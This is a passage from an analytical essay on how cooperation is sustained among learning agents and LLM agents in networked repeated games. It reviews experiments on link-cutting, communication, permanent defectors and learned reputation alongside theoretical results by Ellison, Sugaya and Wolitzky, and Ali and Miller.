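When Qiu removed each agent's record of its dealings with a particular neighbour, cooperation hardly changed, so retaliation against individual partners cannot have been sustaining it. When Qiu removed information about how the whole neighbourhood had behaved, cooperation fell from about 45% to 25%. The agents seem to have followed what their neighbours were doing. Both defection and cooperation could spread that way, but nothing in the result suggests that an agent avoided defecting because it foresaw that defection would spread.

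### Links that agents can cut

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues let agents end relationships. Eight agents started with a dollar each and played 16 rounds. An agent could cooperate by paying 5 cents per neighbour, and each neighbour then received 10 cents. After each round, agents were offered a chance to drop a randomly chosen neighbour or link to a randomly chosen stranger, and they knew how that agent had just behaved. The researchers first presented the study at a workshop in October 2025. The models they used (Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-3) were small and already old by late 2026.

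When all eight agents used the same model, Mistral always cooperated and Llama 3 nearly always did, and their networks gained links. Gemma 3 cooperated 19% of the time on small-world networks, 47% on networks with hubs and 76% on random ones, and its networks tended to lose links.

Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation on random networks to the networks' structure, but the number of neighbours may explain it. In the runs that mixed models, agents began with about 6.25 neighbours on the small-world networks and 2.5 on the random ones. The rules forced agents to defect once they could no longer pay to cooperate. Cooperating with 6.25 neighbours costs 31 cents a round, so an agent that gets nothing back can afford it three times, compared with eight times for an agent with 2.5 neighbours.

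Instructions mattered at least as much as the network. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with a neutral prompt, 89% when told to maximise their own wealth and 93% when told to maximise everyone's. Agents told to maximise their own wealth may have cooperated to avoid losing partners, but testing this would have required a version of the experiment in which nobody could cut links.

Even then, the experiment would have tested only ostracism, the threat of losing the partners one has cheated. A dropped defector loses a link, but the punishment doesn't cascade, because each link's payoff is the same whatever happens to the others, so no other agent gains a reason to drop anyone. New links can also replace lost ones.

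No published experiment with language models appears to test whether the prospect of a cascade deters them. A simple test would be to have an agent play the favour game on the ring of four, where a favour costs 110 and a link is worth 100, and then on the same ring with a diagonal. An agent that foresees cascades and trusts the others to carry them out will do a favour on the plain ring but refuse a request across the diagonal. A generally helpful agent will do both favours, and one that considers only its link with the agent asking will refuse both.

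To separate foresight from trust, the experimenter could first have the agent play with computer players that follow the cascade, and tell it their rule, as Duffy and Xie did with students. If the agent still chooses wrongly on the ring, it either failed to foresee the cascade or failed to act on what it foresaw. Asking it beforehand which links will survive would distinguish these two failures. If it chooses correctly with the computer players but refuses to cooperate when other language models replace them, the likely cause is distrust of those models.

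### What messages and earlier games change

If doubt is the obstacle, letting agents talk may help. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested this in a stag hunt, where cooperating is best for each player as long as all the others cooperate too. Groups of four different models never cooperated without communication, but they cooperated 96.7% of the time when each could first send a single word. The models were from 2024, as were GPT-4o and o1-preview, which behaved the same way.

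Non-binding promises suit a stag hunt, which requires players to trust one another but doesn't tempt them to defect. Madmoun and Lahlou also tried messages in a game where four players could pay into a common pot and then pay to punish one another. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6, so a player got back 0.4 of every token it contributed. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5, because other agents exploited and punished those that announced good intentions. With a factor of 4, contributions reached 100% and payoffs rose slightly, but at that rate a player gets back every token it contributes and so gains nothing by withholding.

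Agents can also learn of a defection through gossip, without a cascade of refusals to spread the news. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies gossip among self-interested agents who take turns being able to help someone. If everyone hears of any defection and stops helping for good, cooperation is an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the receiver. For a favour that costs 110 and brings 210, the threshold is about 0.52. But agents that can talk can also agree to forgive, and this kind of renegotiation undermines grim trigger in the favour game.

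Lessons from earlier games can make agents less trusting. Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play three short games before the punishment game, two of them three-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 summed up the strategic lessons, and the researchers added these to the next prompt. Agents given these lessons earned 153.6 on average, compared with 211.7 for agents that had played no earlier games. One defected from the first round on the grounds that defection was bound to prevail. When the researchers replaced the lessons with neutral remarks, such as advice to consider the options carefully, agents that had played the same games earned 251.1.

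The lessons were sound for the short games, but the agents applied them where they no longer held. An agent that has watched unstable networks collapse could make the same mistake when it joins a stable ring. *The Memory Curse* similarly found that agents that saw more of the past cooperated less. In its three-player game, an agent that saw only two past rounds kept trying to cooperate with two partners that saw eighty. Short memories help cooperation recover, but they also end punishment early.

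### Agents that always defect

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated a society of 104 agents, in which pairs played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. By default, five of the agents were told to always defect. Adding these defectors reduced cooperation from 95.4% to 83.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% for GLM-4.7. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average payoff fell by more than 30%. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are among the newest models in any of these experiments, though no longer among the strongest.

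Part of this fall is automatic, because the average includes the defectors' own actions. If everyone played about equally often, the other GPT-5.5 agents must have cooperated about 87% of the time, 8 points less than before. Defectors made up only about 5% of an ordinary agent's partners, so retaliating against them every time would have lowered its cooperation rate by at most 5 points. The remaining 3 or 4 points must have come from defections among agents that would otherwise have cooperated with each other. For GLM-4.7, the same calculation gives about 5 points from such defections.

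This is the best sign in these experiments that defection spreads among capable language models. But it spread only slightly in five rounds, and the agents could not cut links. The permanent defectors were also told to ignore the consequences, so the experiment could not show whether the threat of spreading defection would have deterred any agent from defecting.

A defector that can respond to others may behave differently. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Qwen agents contributed nothing to a common pot when they played among themselves. One Qwen agent in a group with four Claude agents cooperated 99.5% of the time over 20 rounds, although the group had no enforcer and the agents could not tell which model was which. Cooperation did not hold when two of the five agents were defectors and there was no enforcer.

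## Mistakes, permanent defectors and punishment aimed at the culprit

A cascade destroys the same links whether the first refusal was selfish or accidental. This matters because agents that explore as they learn keep refusing at random, and a large population may also contain agents that never cooperate.

### How long a ring and a quilt last

Nine agents can form a simple ring or a quilt of four triangles. Suppose they all understand the favour game and intend to help, but each refuses one request in forty at random, like the learners in the earlier example that explore 5% of the time. Nobody can repair a lost link. Apart from the random refusals, everyone plays the equilibrium, so any link that is no longer worth doing a favour to keep disappears at once. The results below are calculated from these assumptions and are not published findings.

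In the ring, the first refusal ends all cooperation. With a refusal probability of 0.025, this happens after 40 requests on average. In the quilt, each refusal destroys one triangle, so the last triangle disappears after an average of 160 requests. The difference between the two networks is larger when measured in time, because requests become rarer as links disappear. The table assumes, as before, that each agent has a 1% chance per period of asking each partner.

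| Averages, except the third row | Ring of nine | Four triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Requests until the first loss | 40 | 40 |
| Requests until no links remain | 40 | 160 |
| Chance that some links survive 100 requests | 8% | 76% |
| Periods until the first loss | 222 | 167 |
| Periods until no links remain | 222 | 1,389 |

The quilt suffers its first loss sooner because it has 12 links to the ring's nine, and so more requests that could go wrong.

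Random refusals also make links less valuable, since a link that may soon vanish brings fewer future favours. With a discount factor of 0.99, a link that would be worth 100 without mistakes is worth about 85 in a triangle and 67 in the ring of nine. Links lose more value in larger rings because any member's mistake can end the whole ring. In a ring of 16 or more, two links are together worth less than the 110 an agent gives up by doing a favour, so even fully informed agents would refuse the first request. A quilt can grow to any size without its links losing value in this way, because each triangle depends only on its own three members.

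Reducing exploration over time helps, but it doesn't save most rings. If the refusal rate halves after every 40 requests, the ring of nine has about a 13% chance of surviving indefinitely. The quilt has about an 86% chance of keeping at least one triangle.

### Rare mistakes among strangers

Contagion among strangers has the same weakness as the ring if the punishment never ends. Ellison removes this weakness by adding a public signal that periodically returns everyone to cooperation. Ellison concludes that contagion need not be very fragile, because the equilibrium with this signal withstands small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient.

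The larger the population, the rarer mistakes must be. In the earlier example with four strangers, a punishment continues into the next round with probability 0.6. If each agent defects by mistake once in a thousand rounds and otherwise follows the rule, a punishment is under way at the start of only 0.6% of rounds. This rises to 13% if each agent makes a mistake once in forty rounds. With 100 agents at that same rate, it is 58%, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

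### Agents that never cooperate

Ellison also warned that contagion would fail if even one "crazy" player always defected, because that player would start a new contagion as soon as the signal had ended the last one. Heller and Mohlin (2017) explain in *Observations on Cooperation* that in a large population, an agent that knows about the crazy player will conclude that defection has probably started to spread, even if all its own partners have cooperated for a long time. It then has little reason to go on cooperating.

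Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that no strategy can cope with such players in large anonymous populations. Each player in their model is either rational or a commitment type that always defects. A player's payoff in a round depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action, as it does when strangers meet at random. The number of commitment types must also be uncertain, with n of them about as likely as n + 1. This holds in a large population if each player independently has, say, a 5% chance of being a commitment type.

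The proof compares a rational player with a commitment type:

1. Suppose a rational player decides to defect in every round. If there are n commitment types, the population now behaves exactly as it would with n + 1.
2. Since n and n + 1 are about equally likely, the others have almost no evidence that anyone has deviated. They therefore cannot respond with much more punishment than they would have carried out anyway.
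3. In equilibrium this deviation must not pay. Commitment types therefore cannot earn much more than rational players do.
4. In any round where a rational player cooperates, a defector earns more than that player by at least a fixed amount. Rational players must therefore cooperate very rarely.

Neither patience nor seeing everyone's past actions helps agents that cannot tell whom they are about to meet, because they cannot target the culprit for punishment.

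Sugaya and Wolitzky give an explicit limit on how often rational players can cooperate. The table shows this limit for the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, with a 5% chance that any given player is a commitment type.

| Population | Most that rational players can cooperate |
|---|---|
| 10 | No limit |
| 100 | 71% of the time |
| 1,000 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 7% |

The theorem therefore does not apply to groups as small as those in most experiments with learners. It also depends on uncertainty about the number of defectors. If everyone knew that there were exactly five, they would notice a sixth.

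Heller and Mohlin reach a less bleak conclusion for agents that see part of their partner's record. In their model, agents from an infinite population meet at random, and each sees a few actions drawn from its partner's whole history. A small share of agents are committed to fixed strategies, which may include acting at random. Whether the others can cooperate depends on when defecting is most tempting.

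Heller and Mohlin call a prisoner's dilemma offensive if defecting gains a player more against a cooperator than against a defector. An agent that sometimes defects then does best to defect on partners with good records, since they are the most likely to cooperate. Because a good record attracts defection, agents have no reason to keep one. Defection is the only stable outcome, no matter how many past actions agents see.

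In a defensive dilemma, where defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, agents prefer to defect on partners with bad records. This preference can sustain cooperation if agents see at least two of a partner's past actions. Ordinary agents all cooperate if they see no defections and all defect if they see two or more, but only some defect if they see exactly one. If none did, an agent could safely defect now and then, because two defections would rarely appear in the same small sample. Defection would spread through the population if all of them did, because each defection would lead to two more on average.

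In their example, defecting gains 1 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, agents see two of a partner's past actions, and the committed agents choose at random. A partner whose sample shows one defection has a one in six chance of defecting now, so defecting on it gains an average of 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3. On average, two later partners will see this defection. If a share q of them retaliate and the defector loses 4 each time, the expected loss is 8q. The gain equals the expected loss when q is one sixth. Agents are then indifferent between cooperating and defecting, as the equilibrium requires.

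The usual payoffs in the preceding sections lie on the border between the two cases, because defecting gains 1 whatever the partner does. Cooperation is possible with these payoffs too, but a small group that switched together to another strategy could do at least as well as everyone else.

### Is an exploring learner noisy or committed?

These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Ellison keeps the population fixed and makes mistakes rare. An agent returns to the rule after a mistake, so chance mistakes provoke far less punishment than a permanent defector would. Sugaya and Wolitzky keep the chance of a permanent defector fixed and let the population grow until one more defector makes no noticeable difference. Heller and Mohlin's agents see some of a partner's record before acting, so they can treat partners differently, which Sugaya and Wolitzky's anonymous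 agents cannot do.

A learner's random actions are closest to Ellison's noise, because the learner defects by chance in one round and returns to its usual strategy in the next. But if each learner's exploration rate stays the same as the population grows, the total number of mistakes rises with every agent added.

The same learner can also resemble a commitment type if it has settled on defecting. Suppose its exploration rate has fallen to 0.00001 and half of its random choices are to cooperate. It then cooperates about once in 200,000 rounds. Partners with a discount factor of 0.99 give almost no weight to anything more than a few hundred rounds away, so to them it is a permanent defector. Meylahn and Schäfer's learners, which never stop exploring, move in and out of constant defection and are committed only for a time.

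I therefore expect cooperation to survive exploration alone in small groups that have some way of starting again. I don't expect the same in large anonymous populations if some learners get stuck defecting. The theorems describe equilibria, and learners may cooperate for a while without being in one, but a learner that tried defecting constantly in such a population would do better than by cooperating.

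### When agents can recognise one another

Agents that recognise their partners can play a separate grim trigger with each of them. A permanent defector then loses everyone's cooperation, while the others go on cooperating among themselves. But any two members of a large population rarely meet. With random meetings and the usual payoffs, pairwise punishment deters defection only if δ is at least (N − 1)/N, which is 0.75 for four agents and 0.999 for a thousand. Contagion requires a δ of only 0.69 for four agents, and its advantage grows with the population. However, a few permanent defectors can ruin the cooperation that contagion sustains.

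In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) find that cooperation among recognisable agents can survive permanent defectors in a large population only if the other agents can hold a defector's payoff below the population average. If every available punishment hurts everyone else as much as the defector, a rational player does better by defecting too, and cooperation collapses.

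When favours also benefit bystanders, refusing favours to a defector may not be enough to sustain cooperation, because the defector still benefits from the favours others do for one another. Suppose the giver of a favour loses 110, the receiver gains 210 and everyone else gains X. In a large population, cooperation fails if X is more than 50, which is half of 210 − 110. If X is below 50, patient agents who see everything can sustain it. Similarly, if agents can contribute to a public good and reward one another, permanent free-riders make provision impossible, even though the rewards can be limited to contributors. Fines on those who don't contribute make provision possible again.

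A ring fails this requirement and a quilt meets it, although the theorem does not cover the favour game. In the ring of nine, an agent that always refuses leaves everyone with nothing, and it is the only one that has not done a favour. In the quilt, the same agent ends cooperation only in its own triangle, which leaves nine links intact, or in two triangles if it sits at a shared corner, which leaves six.

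### Why a victim may keep quiet

Ostracism targets punishment more narrowly than a quilt does, because it punishes only the defector. In a network where agents see only their own dealings, it requires victims to report what happened to them. In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) examine whether victims would make those reports.

The model is close to their earlier one, in which pairs meet at random and choose how much to put at stake, except that partners now talk before they act and can hide past dealings but not invent them. In the triangle of Ana, Ben and Carla, suppose again that all future meetings with one partner are together worth ten times a meeting today. Two agents alone can then sustain stakes of 10. If a cheat lost both partners for good, the three could sustain 20 as long as everyone, including the cheat, had to report honestly. If victims always reported but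 a cheat could hide its own guilt, they could sustain about 13.2.

Suppose Ana has cheated Ben, and Ben meets Carla, who doesn't know about it. If he tells her, they will both exclude Ana. They will then have only each other, so they will lower their stakes to 10. At those stakes, the relationship is worth 110 to Ben, counting today's meeting. If he says nothing, Carla will offer stakes of 13.2. Cheating her once would then gain him 13.2 + 13.2², or about 188, so he keeps quiet and cheats.

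The same happens at any stakes above 10, the level at which cheating once is worth as much as cooperating forever. Ali and Miller prove that permanent exclusion never does better than punishment within each pair, however many agents there are. Extra opportunities to talk do not change this. Rewarding victims for reporting can help in some games, but with symmetric play it cannot raise an agent's payoff from a partner above the most the pair could provide without outside help.

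Ben is tempted to cheat Carla because Ana's exclusion leaves him with one fewer partner, and so with less to lose. Contagion relies on this temptation, because Ben passes the punishment on by cheating Carla. Under ostracism, he has to stay honest even though he now has less reason to.

Forgiveness restores some of that reason. If Ana will eventually return, Ben may miss the chance to work with her again if he cheats Carla, because he could still be excluded when Ana comes back. Ali and Miller construct an equilibrium in which each guilty agent returns at its own random time. It does better than permanent exclusion if agents are patient enough or numerous enough. With the future worth ten meetings, four agents are enough. The advantage disappeared in a version where everyone returned at once, because Ben would then lose nothing extra by becoming guilty too.

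Public records of meetings can also make permanent exclusion work again. If everyone knows when two agents met, an agent that stays silent about a meeting reveals that it is hiding something. Ali and Miller suggest that partners could sign and time-stamp a notice before each meeting and send it to a public register. The agents must also be able to prove what happened, because otherwise Ana and Ben would both prefer to claim that all went well.

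### Fixed roles and working off a debt

Reporting is much easier when only one side can gain by cheating. *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2020) studies buyers and sellers who trade repeatedly. If the buyer pays first, he gains nothing by underpaying because the seller can withhold the goods, so only the seller is tempted to cheat. Reporting a dishonest seller gives other sellers no reason to trust the buyer less, so he can tell the truth. Permanent exclusion then supports as much trade as it would if all innocent traders had to be honest, even when reports can't be verified. If both sides act at the same time, both are tempted, and exclusion again does no better than punishment within pairs.

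Partners who exchange favours do not have this advantage. Only one of them is tempted at each request, but they take turns being asked, so both have to be trustworthy.

Miller and Tan avoid exclusion in their 2021 draft, where partners act one after the other and can choose who goes first. An agent that has cheated must always go first, and must work hard enough that the relationship is worth nothing to it and its innocent partner earns as much as before. Innocent partners therefore lose nothing by telling the truth and have as much reason as before to cooperate with one another. Each agent needs to know only its own partners and the links among them.

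A guilty agent may still try to slow the spread of news about its cheating. Miller and Tan describe an agent with many partners who all know one well-connected agent. After cheating one partner, the guilty agent does better if it behaves well towards the well-connected agent for a while, because it can then cheat more of the others before they hear. Restitution still deters the agent, because innocent agents pass the news on by themselves.

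This arrangement handles a single lapse very well. It is less suited to an agent that never cooperates, because that agent will not do the work it owes. Its partners then lose both that work and a relationship that gave them a reason to cooperate with others.

### Learners that develop reputations

All these equilibria take the meaning of guilt as given. For *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Song, Huang and colleagues built learners that have to work it out for themselves. In their method, COOPER, every agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for each of the others, starting at 0. It updates the scores in two steps:

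1. Before each game, one neural network combines the agent's scores with those of its neighbours in a social network.
2. After the game, a second neural network adjusts the score of the agent's latest partner, based on their last two encounters.

A third network uses the scores to choose an action. All three networks learn only from the game's rewards, so the agents are never told that a high score is good or that a defector deserves a low one.

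The main experiments used ten agents, paired at random for 50 rounds at a time. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 0.3 and raised its partner's by 0.5. Agents gossiped through the social network, but it did not determine who played whom. On a network with hubs, the agents came to cooperate 72.6% of the time. Cooperation fell when they learned without gossip, and never developed when they could not adjust scores after their own encounters.

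Cooperation was much lower in larger groups, at 39.8% among 30 agents and 33.6% among 60. Song and colleagues suggest that gossip travelled too slowly, since the average distance between agents rose from about 1.6 links to about 3. All three groups had the same number of training steps, so the larger ones may also have needed longer to learn. Starting scores also affected cooperation, which was only 38% among ten agents when everyone began with a perfect score of 1.

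The method forced the agents in these experiments to report their scores truthfully. When Song and colleagues let them manipulate the scores they passed on in a preliminary test, cooperation among ten agents dropped from 72.6% to 47%. The victims in Ali and Miller's model can only withhold information, whereas these agents could also spread false scores.

When everyone could gossip with everyone, the agents learned a strange strategy in which they tended to defect on a partner after cooperating with it and cooperate after defecting. In a simplified two-agent version described by Song and colleagues, each agent lowers its partner's score by 1 after cooperating, raises it by 1 after defecting, and cooperates if the score is above −0.3. Two such agents cooperate in one round and defect in the next, for an average payoff of 0.1.

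Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium because an agent that defects once out of turn gains 0.3 and then loses 0.3. But an agent that always defects does better. Under the simplified rule, its partner's moves depend only on the partner's own previous moves, so the partner keeps cooperating every other round. The defector collects 0.5 each time the partner cooperates, an average of 0.25 per round, so the rule doesn't deter defection. The trained agents may be harder to exploit because they also respond to their own reputation, which the simplified rule leaves out.

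On the network with hubs, by contrast, agents with few links sometimes defected after both sides had cooperated at the last meeting, and otherwise always cooperated. Defecting on them therefore brought no retaliation at the next meeting. The 72.6% figure is good evidence that the learners could coordinate through scores, but it does little to show that the threat of a bad reputation kept them cooperating.

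Other experiments by Song and colleagues are more convincing on that point. They placed one learner among nine agents that followed fixed rules. These agents copied a partner's last move and refused to cooperate with anyone whose score was too low. The learner soon cooperated often enough to keep its score up. In a mixed group, it cooperated slightly less with agents that would have helped it regardless. Like the students who faced Duffy and Xie's computer players, it learned to cooperate when others already carried out the punishment reliably.

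### What each arrangement asks and what it risks

| Arrangement | What a learner must find out | Damage from one mistake | Damage from one permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of nine | That a refusal will pass through all the others and end its second link | All 9 links | All 9 links |
| Four triangles | Which of its links belong to the same triangle | 3 of 12 links | 3 or 6 of 12 links |
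| Contagion with a signal | How fast defection spreads and how long it will last | Defection spreads until the signal | Each new start soon fails |
| Temporary exclusion | That honest reports pay and that exclusion ends | The culprit's relationships, for a time | The defector's own relationships |
| Restitution | That working off a debt is worthwhile | None to innocent partners afterwards | The defector's work, and its partners' extra reason to behave |
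| Learned reputation | What a score means, while the others are learning it too | A changed score, which can recover | Unknown unless the others learn to refuse it |

An agent at a shared corner has to do more in the quilt than in the ring, but the quilt's losses get back to the refuser sooner. The last three arrangements limit the damage further, but they require agents to pass on information and agree on what it means.

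If punishments end, a learner can also make the same mistake more than once and still have something to lose. The quilt allows only four collapses, but Ana would need about 160 to judge the value of her last link in a slowly collapsing triangle.

The favour game could also include forgiveness if a collapsed network returned after a fixed delay. With one random refusal in forty and the same values as in the survival calculation, the delay would have to be at least 97 periods for a triangle and 144 for a ring of nine to deter deliberate refusals. With those delays, the triangle would be intact about 87% of the time and the ring about 61%. The agents would also have to wait out the delay, even though all of them would gain by ending it early.
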